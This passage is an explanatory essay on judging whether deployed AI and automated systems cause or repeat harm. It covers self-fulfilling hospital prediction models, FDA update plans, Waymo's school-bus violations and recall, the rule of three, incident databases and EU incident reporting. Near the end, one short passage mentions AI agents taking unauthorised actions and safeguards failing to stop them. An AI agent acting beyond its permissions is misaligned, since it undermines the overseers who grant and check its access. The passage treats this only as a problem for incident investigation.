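*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows mathematically that a model can be calibrated on the outcomes it helps to cause and still have the highest possible performative risk, which is its average loss on those outcomes. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that institutions should keep examining the effects of their models instead of looking for an equilibrium. The third row of the table supports that view, at least for hospitals.

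### When withholding care makes a prediction come true

When a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, doctors sometimes give it only to patients with a good outlook. A prediction that a patient will do poorly can then cause that outcome, because the patient doesn't get the treatment.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of radiotherapy for people in the last stage of cancer. A hospital that has treated everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer on average. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it would have helped.

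With invented figures for 100 patients in each group, the results might look like this:

| | Alive at six months, slow-growing | Alive at six months, fast-growing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, and the model's AUROC rises because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. Checking calibration would reveal a problem, since the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But if the developer responds by retraining the model, it will predict 20%, the calibration error will disappear, and the hospital will keep withholding treatment.

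Whether a change in AUROC is good news depends on whom the hospital treats now and whom it treated before. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for a simple case in which the hospital had treated either everyone or no one:

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Earlier practice | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Treated no one | Harm | Benefit |
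| High-risk patients | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The hospital with 1,000 patients belongs in the first row, where a falling AUROC is a sign of success. The table does not apply directly to sepsis alerts, because doctors were already treating some patients before the alerts existed. It also assumes the model separates patients by a single yes-or-no feature.

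In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if its use made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which goes a little too far. If radiotherapy had done nothing for the fast-growing tumours, withdrawing it would have spared those patients the side effects, as the hospital intended, without changing their survival.

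### Separating the model's error from its effect

An auditor can tell a wrong prediction from a prevented death by finding out what happens to similar patients when nobody acts on the prediction. The most direct way is to hide the scores of randomly chosen patients. In the first example, 40% of the patients with hidden scores would die, compared with 20% of the others. The 40% rate confirms the prediction, and the difference between the two rates measures the benefit of acting on it.

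Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, note that hiding a model's output is ethically difficult once clinicians depend on it, because doing so may put patients at risk. A trial before full adoption partly avoids this problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to some care-givers and not to others. Randomising individual patients gives a less reliable comparison, because a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may start to treat the rest differently.

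*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial of machine-learning alerts in Thailand. With the alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving at the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. Because the researchers assigned the alerts at random, the alerts probably caused the faster treatment. Faster treatment does not always improve outcomes, though. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reviews one randomised study of sepsis monitoring that found shorter stays and lower mortality, and another that found no material effect on the sepsis outcomes it measured.

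Hospitals can also introduce a model in stages. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the model, but researchers randomise the order. During the rollout, they can compare sites that have the model with sites still waiting, which helps separate its effect from seasonal changes. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for such a trial, which does not yet have results.

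Dutta and colleagues used silent running, which measures a model's errors without letting the model affect anyone's care. This method cannot measure whether the alerts would help. It also does not show what would happen to patients without treatment, because doctors still act on their own judgement and on older warning systems. Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) use data from King's College Hospital in London to argue in *The early warning paradox* that ignoring those older systems can lead to paradoxical results.

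When a model is already in use, detailed records of treatment allow a partial correction. Ansari and colleagues first estimate the model's effect on the outcome:

effect of model = (effect of treatment × share treated after adoption) − (effect of treatment × share treated before)

They then use it to recover the share of patients with alerts who would have had the outcome if the hospital had not adopted the model:

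corrected share = observed share − (effect of model / share of patients with alerts)

Suppose the 1,000 patients in the first example are the only ones with alerts among 10,000. The hospital treated none of the 10,000 before it introduced the model and 10% afterwards, and the treatment lowers the risk of death by 0.20. The effect of the model is −0.20 × 0.10 = −0.02. The corrected share is 0.20 − (−0.02 / 0.10) = 0.40, which matches the model's original prediction.

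In simulations, Ansari and colleagues raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. Although the model had not changed, the uncorrected estimate of the share of alerts that were right was then off by about 65%, while the corrected estimate stayed close to the truth. The correction method needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect. It also handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not suit the Epic model, which scores patients repeatedly.

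Estimating a treatment's effect is hard because doctors do not choose patients at random. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* discusses a sepsis system for which in-hospital deaths were 18.7% lower, in relative terms, when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. Staff may respond faster to patients whose infection is obvious, or on shifts with more nurses, and either could affect survival. Adding treatment to the model's inputs can make the estimate worse. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may learn that treatment is a sign of high risk.

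### Planned updates under US rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A maker must normally apply again before significantly changing a device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain changes in advance, so the maker can carry them out without applying again. The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). It issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

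According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should have three parts. For a sepsis model, they might contain the following:

1. **Planned changes.** The maker will retrain the model each year on the hospital's latest records, with the same inputs.
2. **Method.** The plan states which records the maker will use, what accuracy the new version must reach on separate test patients, and how hospitals will install it.
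3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, such as the risk of missing more cases among older patients.

The guidance also covers labelling and quality control. It explains when a change still requires a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

A maker could follow such a plan exactly and still cause the deaths in the first example. If the plan allowed retraining whenever predicted and observed deaths differed by more than five percentage points, the gap between the predicted 40% and the observed 20% would trigger an update. The new version would pass its accuracy test because 20% of the patients in the latest records died. The test would not show that more patients had survived because of the old version's predictions.

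van Amsterdam and colleagues raised this objection to the FDA's earlier principles for change control plans, which they thought relied mostly on monitoring predictive performance. Their criticism predates the final guidance, but it applies to any plan that judges updates by accuracy alone. Many products may not have even that much monitoring. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after release.

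A safer plan would track how many patients receive treatment and how many die, before and after each update. Other changes in care could affect these numbers too, so the maker could also send each update to a random half of its hospitals first. In the example, 40% of patients would die in the hospitals with the update and 20% in the others, and the maker could withdraw the update before sending it to the remaining hospitals.

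## Recalls and incident records: did the harm recur after the repair?

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, updated its whole affected fleet within two weeks in November 2025, after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. This left no group of affected cars without the update to compare against, as there would be if a developer sent an update to a random half of the hospitals it supplies. To judge whether Waymo's update worked, investigators have to compare incidents before and after it, using records from school-bus cameras, police, the company and two US safety agencies.

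### Violations in Austin and Atlanta

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, called a stop arm, while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only this incident, but the agency thought earlier ones were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

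The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own video. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that bus drivers had not mentioned any problem with Waymo cars. The footage showed 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Atlanta's schools counted six between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Neither city reported an injury.

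Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's formal notice to NHTSA, explains why the cars moved off. Waymo's software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software could wrongly treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car forward to clear the path.

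Waymo describes a remedy that changes the decision rule so that staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out takes priority over getting out of the way. The same release contained other changes to behaviour around school buses, so if violations had stopped, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible.

### The repair and the violations that followed

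Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in cars passing school buses. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix before its next regular update, and it installed the fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

On 5 November Waymo assured the Austin school district (Austin ISD) that software updates were in place. The district replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five more violations had occurred since then. It told Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused.

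Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November, when Waymo was still installing the update, so the cars involved may not have had it yet. The later violations are stronger evidence:

- Waymo received its 20th Austin citation of the school year on 1 December, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).
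- In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. Its transport director says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed.
- On 19 December, a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus, as Blad (2026) describes in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

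Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December and filed it five days later. The recall was a formal notice of a safety defect, and no car had to visit a workshop because the fix had already been on the cars for three weeks. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the fix was sufficient.

By mid-January the Austin district had counted 24 violations, five more than by mid-November. That is about 0.6 a week over the two months, compared with the district's figure of 1.5 a week for the earlier period. School buses do not run during the holidays, so if three of those weeks were holidays, the rate was about 0.9 a week. With so few violations, even that drop could be due to chance.

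### The remote assistant's wrong answer

One of the January violations had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce rules, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a five-lane road in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, and nobody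 crashed.

Here the car stopped correctly, but the assistant it contacted gave the wrong answer. This is a real example of the weakness in Plaut and colleagues' safety guarantee, under which an agent is only about as safe as the mentor it relies on. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the assistant's answer may be only part of it. For instance, the software could have kept the car waiting for the stop arms regardless of the assistant's answer.

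The question also suggests that the software was unsure whether the bus's signals were on. *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by automated-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman, quotes a Waymo statement about collecting data with the Austin district on different light patterns. Collecting that data would make sense if some violations came from trouble recognising signals, a cause the recall report does not give. This possible cause would explain how violations could continue after Waymo had corrected the fault it described.

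### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In a recall query, the agency examines whether a recall went far enough or its remedy worked. According to NHTSA's filing, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The agency will assess the remedy and investigate what caused the later incidents.

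The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. The total number of incidents in the filing is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post by a writer who read the filing. The filing lists eight citations from Austin, fewer than the 19 violations in news reports, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

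If NHTSA's dates are right, Waymo cars kept passing school buses after the whole fleet had the update. But the word "majority" does not tell us whether they did so more or less often. About 13 weeks separated the August release from the completed remedy, and another 50 weeks passed before the query opened. Suppose NHTSA had recorded 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second:

| Period | Incidents | Weeks | Incidents per week |
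|---|---|---|---|
| August release to completed remedy | 20 | 13 | 1.5 |
| Completed remedy to recall query | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |

In this invented case, 60% of the incidents came after the remedy, but the weekly rate fell by about 60%. The real figures could just as well show no improvement, and the period after the remedy includes a summer holiday, when few school buses were on the road.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that is accurate, citations seem to have continued until about March, some four months after the remedy. A later software change may have worked where the November one did not.

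EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that Waymo will answer NHTSA's questions and wants to keep discussing how recalls should work for software that is updated over time. The query was still open as of 20 November.

### Deciding what counts as the same failure

A claim that a failure has recurred needs a definition of that failure. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions that the agency sent Waymo during its first investigation, defines it by behaviour. It covers any passing of a school bus while the stop arm is out or while passengers are getting on or off, and also passing a bus that is just preparing to load. Waymo's recall report defines the defect by its cause as well. The two definitions give different answers for some events:

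| Event | Passed a stopped school bus? | Defect described in the recall? |
|---|---|---|
| Any Atlanta violation before the August 2025 release | Yes | No, by Waymo's account |
| Violations behind the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect | Yes | Yes, by Waymo's account |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Yes | Apparently not |
| Waymo car hits a child near a school in Santa Monica, January 2026 | No | No |

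If recurrence is defined narrowly, as the same defect returning, Waymo could truthfully report none even while its cars kept passing school buses. If it is defined broadly, as the same behaviour from any cause, a good repair could look like a failure because a separate fault produced that behaviour. A useful report would include both counts, because the broad one matters most for the children's safety and engineers can use the narrow one to check whether their explanation was right.

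A repair also tests that explanation, much as the intervention experiments test a model's stated reasons. If a car passes buses because its software classifies the car as blocking them, removing that cause should stop the car from passing them. If violations continue after the repair, the explanation was wrong, the repair did not fully remove the cause, or there was more than one cause.

Waymo's figures are consistent with a second cause of the violations before the repair. By 14 November the two school districts had recorded 25 violations, while Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect. Some of the remaining violations may never have led to citations, and others probably happened too early for the August release to have caused them.

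Whether Waymo's failures around road construction count as a recurrence also depends on the definition. In June 2026, the company recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed another recall for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep going, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports.

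This looks like a recurrence, but the repair failed only if the later incidents involved cars that already had a remedy for the June defect. To check, an investigator would need the date of each incident and the software version the car was running. Entering a closed lane may also have a different cause from failing to recognise a construction zone.

### Exposures and software versions

NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. This count is the denominator needed to calculate how often the harm recurred. However, NHTSA asked for one total per vehicle, without a breakdown by date. To compare rates before and after the repair, the agency would also need to know how many encounters happened with each version of the software.

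For 12 days during the rollout, some cars had the update and others did not, on the same streets and in the same school term. Waymo could have recorded encounters by version and compared the two groups, ideally after choosing at random which cars got the update first. Violations were rare, so 12 days of data would probably have revealed only a large difference.

According to Blad, Waymo's chief safety officer told a local television station in January that the company's cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week and did so better than human drivers. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, compared with Waymo's 24, but human drivers also encounter far more school buses. Testing the claim would require the number of illegal passes per encounter for both Waymo and human drivers.

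Each new software release can change the risk. Waymo's feature for getting out of the way of buses existed before August 2025, but the company says it caused this problem only after an update to another part of the system. A clean record under one version is therefore weaker evidence about the next. The risk can also change without an update, through the kind of drift that hospital auditors monitor.

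NHTSA asked for the exact version involved in each incident. The new query covers about three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to EcoloAuto, so its count could miss incidents involving the rest.

### The rule of three

After a run with no repeats, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on how high the repeat rate could still be.

Let p be the probability of a repeat at each exposure. If exposures are independent, the chance of no repeats in n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

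(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

upper limit on p ≈ 3 / n

If the harm has not recurred in n exposures since the repair, its recurrence rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 exposures, that limit is about 0.3%. The approximation is poor for short records. After ten exposures it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. If the harm has recurred once, the limit is about 4.7/n, and if it has recurred twice, about 6.3/n.

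Suppose Waymo's cars meet 2,000 stopped school buses a week and there have been 20 school weeks since March, which makes 40,000 encounters. If there were no violations, we could be 95% confident that the violation rate was below 3/40,000, or 0.0075%. At 2,000 encounters a week, a rate just below that limit would still mean about one violation every seven weeks.

If Waymo had installed a new release four weeks ago, only 8,000 of those encounters would involve the current software. The limit on that version's violation rate would be 0.0375%, or one violation every nine or ten days.

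The rule also assumes that encounters are independent. But a robotaxi may pass the same bus at the same stop every weekday, and if it handles that stop correctly on Monday, it will probably do so on Tuesday. Forty thousand encounters at a few hundred stops are weaker evidence than the same number spread over many different roads, because the fleet may not have passed the unusual stop where the software fails.

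### Why citations are not violations

Waymo's reply concerns citations, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees it, identifies the car and reports it, and the police then act. In the first event that Waymo attributes to the defect, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and it led to no citation.

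The chance of detecting a violation also varies by city. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, and even there the district discovered the problem only when it went back through the video. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented violations by driverless cars, but that is weak evidence of good driving unless its buses have similar cameras and somebody checks the footage.

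The rule of three can allow for missed violations. If only a share d of violations leads to citations, the chance of a citation at each encounter is p × d, so

upper limit on p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If one violation in ten leads to a citation, the upper limit on the violation rate after 40,000 encounters without a citation rises from 0.0075% to 0.075%. At 2,000 encounters a week, that allows 1.5 violations a week, the rate Austin complained about in November 2025. Under these assumptions, eight months without a citation would not rule out violations at that rate nationwide.

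The true detection rate may be much higher, and Waymo's record may really have improved. The company could make a stronger case by publishing the number of encounters since March and the number of violations it found through its own monitoring. NHTSA has already asked how Waymo learned of each incident and whether it led to a citation.

A citation that arrives after a repair may be for a violation that happened before it, so investigators should sort incidents by the date they happened, not the date of the citation. NHTSA asked for both dates.

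The number of reports can also exceed the number of incidents. NHTSA told Waymo to count every report separately, so a crash with a customer complaint and an internal report would add one to each of three totals. This helps the agency check whether Waymo's records are complete, but adding the totals would count that crash three times.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly from the news, about events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Sean McGregor explained its purpose in a 2020 paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. He argued that companies building AI kept making the same mistakes partly because they had no shared record of past failures. Aviation already keeps such records, so that one airline can learn from another's accident.

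The database separates reports from incidents, so ten news articles about one crash are ten reports of one incident. Editors can also list an event as a "variant" of an earlier incident if the cause, the harm and the AI system are similar. They could record Austin's 24 violations as one incident with 23 variants or as 24 incidents, so the number of incidents does not measure how often a failure recurred.

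Grouping incidents by cause is especially difficult because news reports rarely establish the cause. For example, an editor who read about the Austin violations in November 2025 would have had good reason to group them with those in Atlanta, because the NTSB's account of the remote assistant did not appear until March 2026.

Reporting bias also affects the counts, because some failures attract more attention than others and attention changes over time. A technology-policy researcher quoted by Blad thinks the school-bus cases drew more public attention than other robotaxi problems because they involved young children. Suppose a type of chatbot error harms 100 people in one year, and journalists report five cases. The next year it harms only 50, but a well-known lawsuit has made journalists look for it, and they report 15. The database would show three times as many cases even though half as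 many people were harmed.

Conversely, coverage can fall as a failure becomes familiar. Journalists may cover the first robotaxi that blocks a fire engine but not the fiftieth, so the problem would seem from the record to have gone away.

The database also has no count of exposures, so researchers cannot calculate a repeat rate from it. It is more useful as evidence that a failure has happened before, so that a developer cannot reasonably call it unforeseeable. Testers could also use its entries to design staged repeats. For example, they could base a simulated test on the January violation, with a remote assistant giving a wrong answer while the stop arm is plainly visible.

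Records of AI agents have the same limitations. In 2026, AI developers reported further unauthorised actions by their agents. To decide whether a safeguard failed, an investigator would need to know whether the later actions had the same cause as the earlier ones, how many opportunities the agents had to take such actions, and which model and safeguards were running. Developers may also have searched their logs more thoroughly after the first incidents, as Austin searched its video, and found actions they would previously have missed.

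### Mandatory reporting in the EU

Mandatory reporting can reduce dependence on journalists. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include some used in areas such as hiring, education and essential services, as well as some in regulated products.

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

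- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident once it has established that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach of rights or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report and add the rest later.

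The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Otherwise, an overnight software update could erase the version that failed.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). In practice, the reporting duty should start to matter on those dates. A separate duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2025 to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

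Medical devices have their own EU reporting rules, so the maker of a sepsis model sold as a device would use Article 73 to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Cars also come mainly under separate vehicle rules.

The definition of a serious incident will leave out many early warnings, because a system that repeatedly makes a dangerous mistake without seriously hurting anyone may never trigger a report. The Austin violations were such mistakes, and a record limited to crashes would have missed them. Article 73 also does not require the number of exposures, so authorities will need to request it separately to know whether a repair has lowered the repeat rate.
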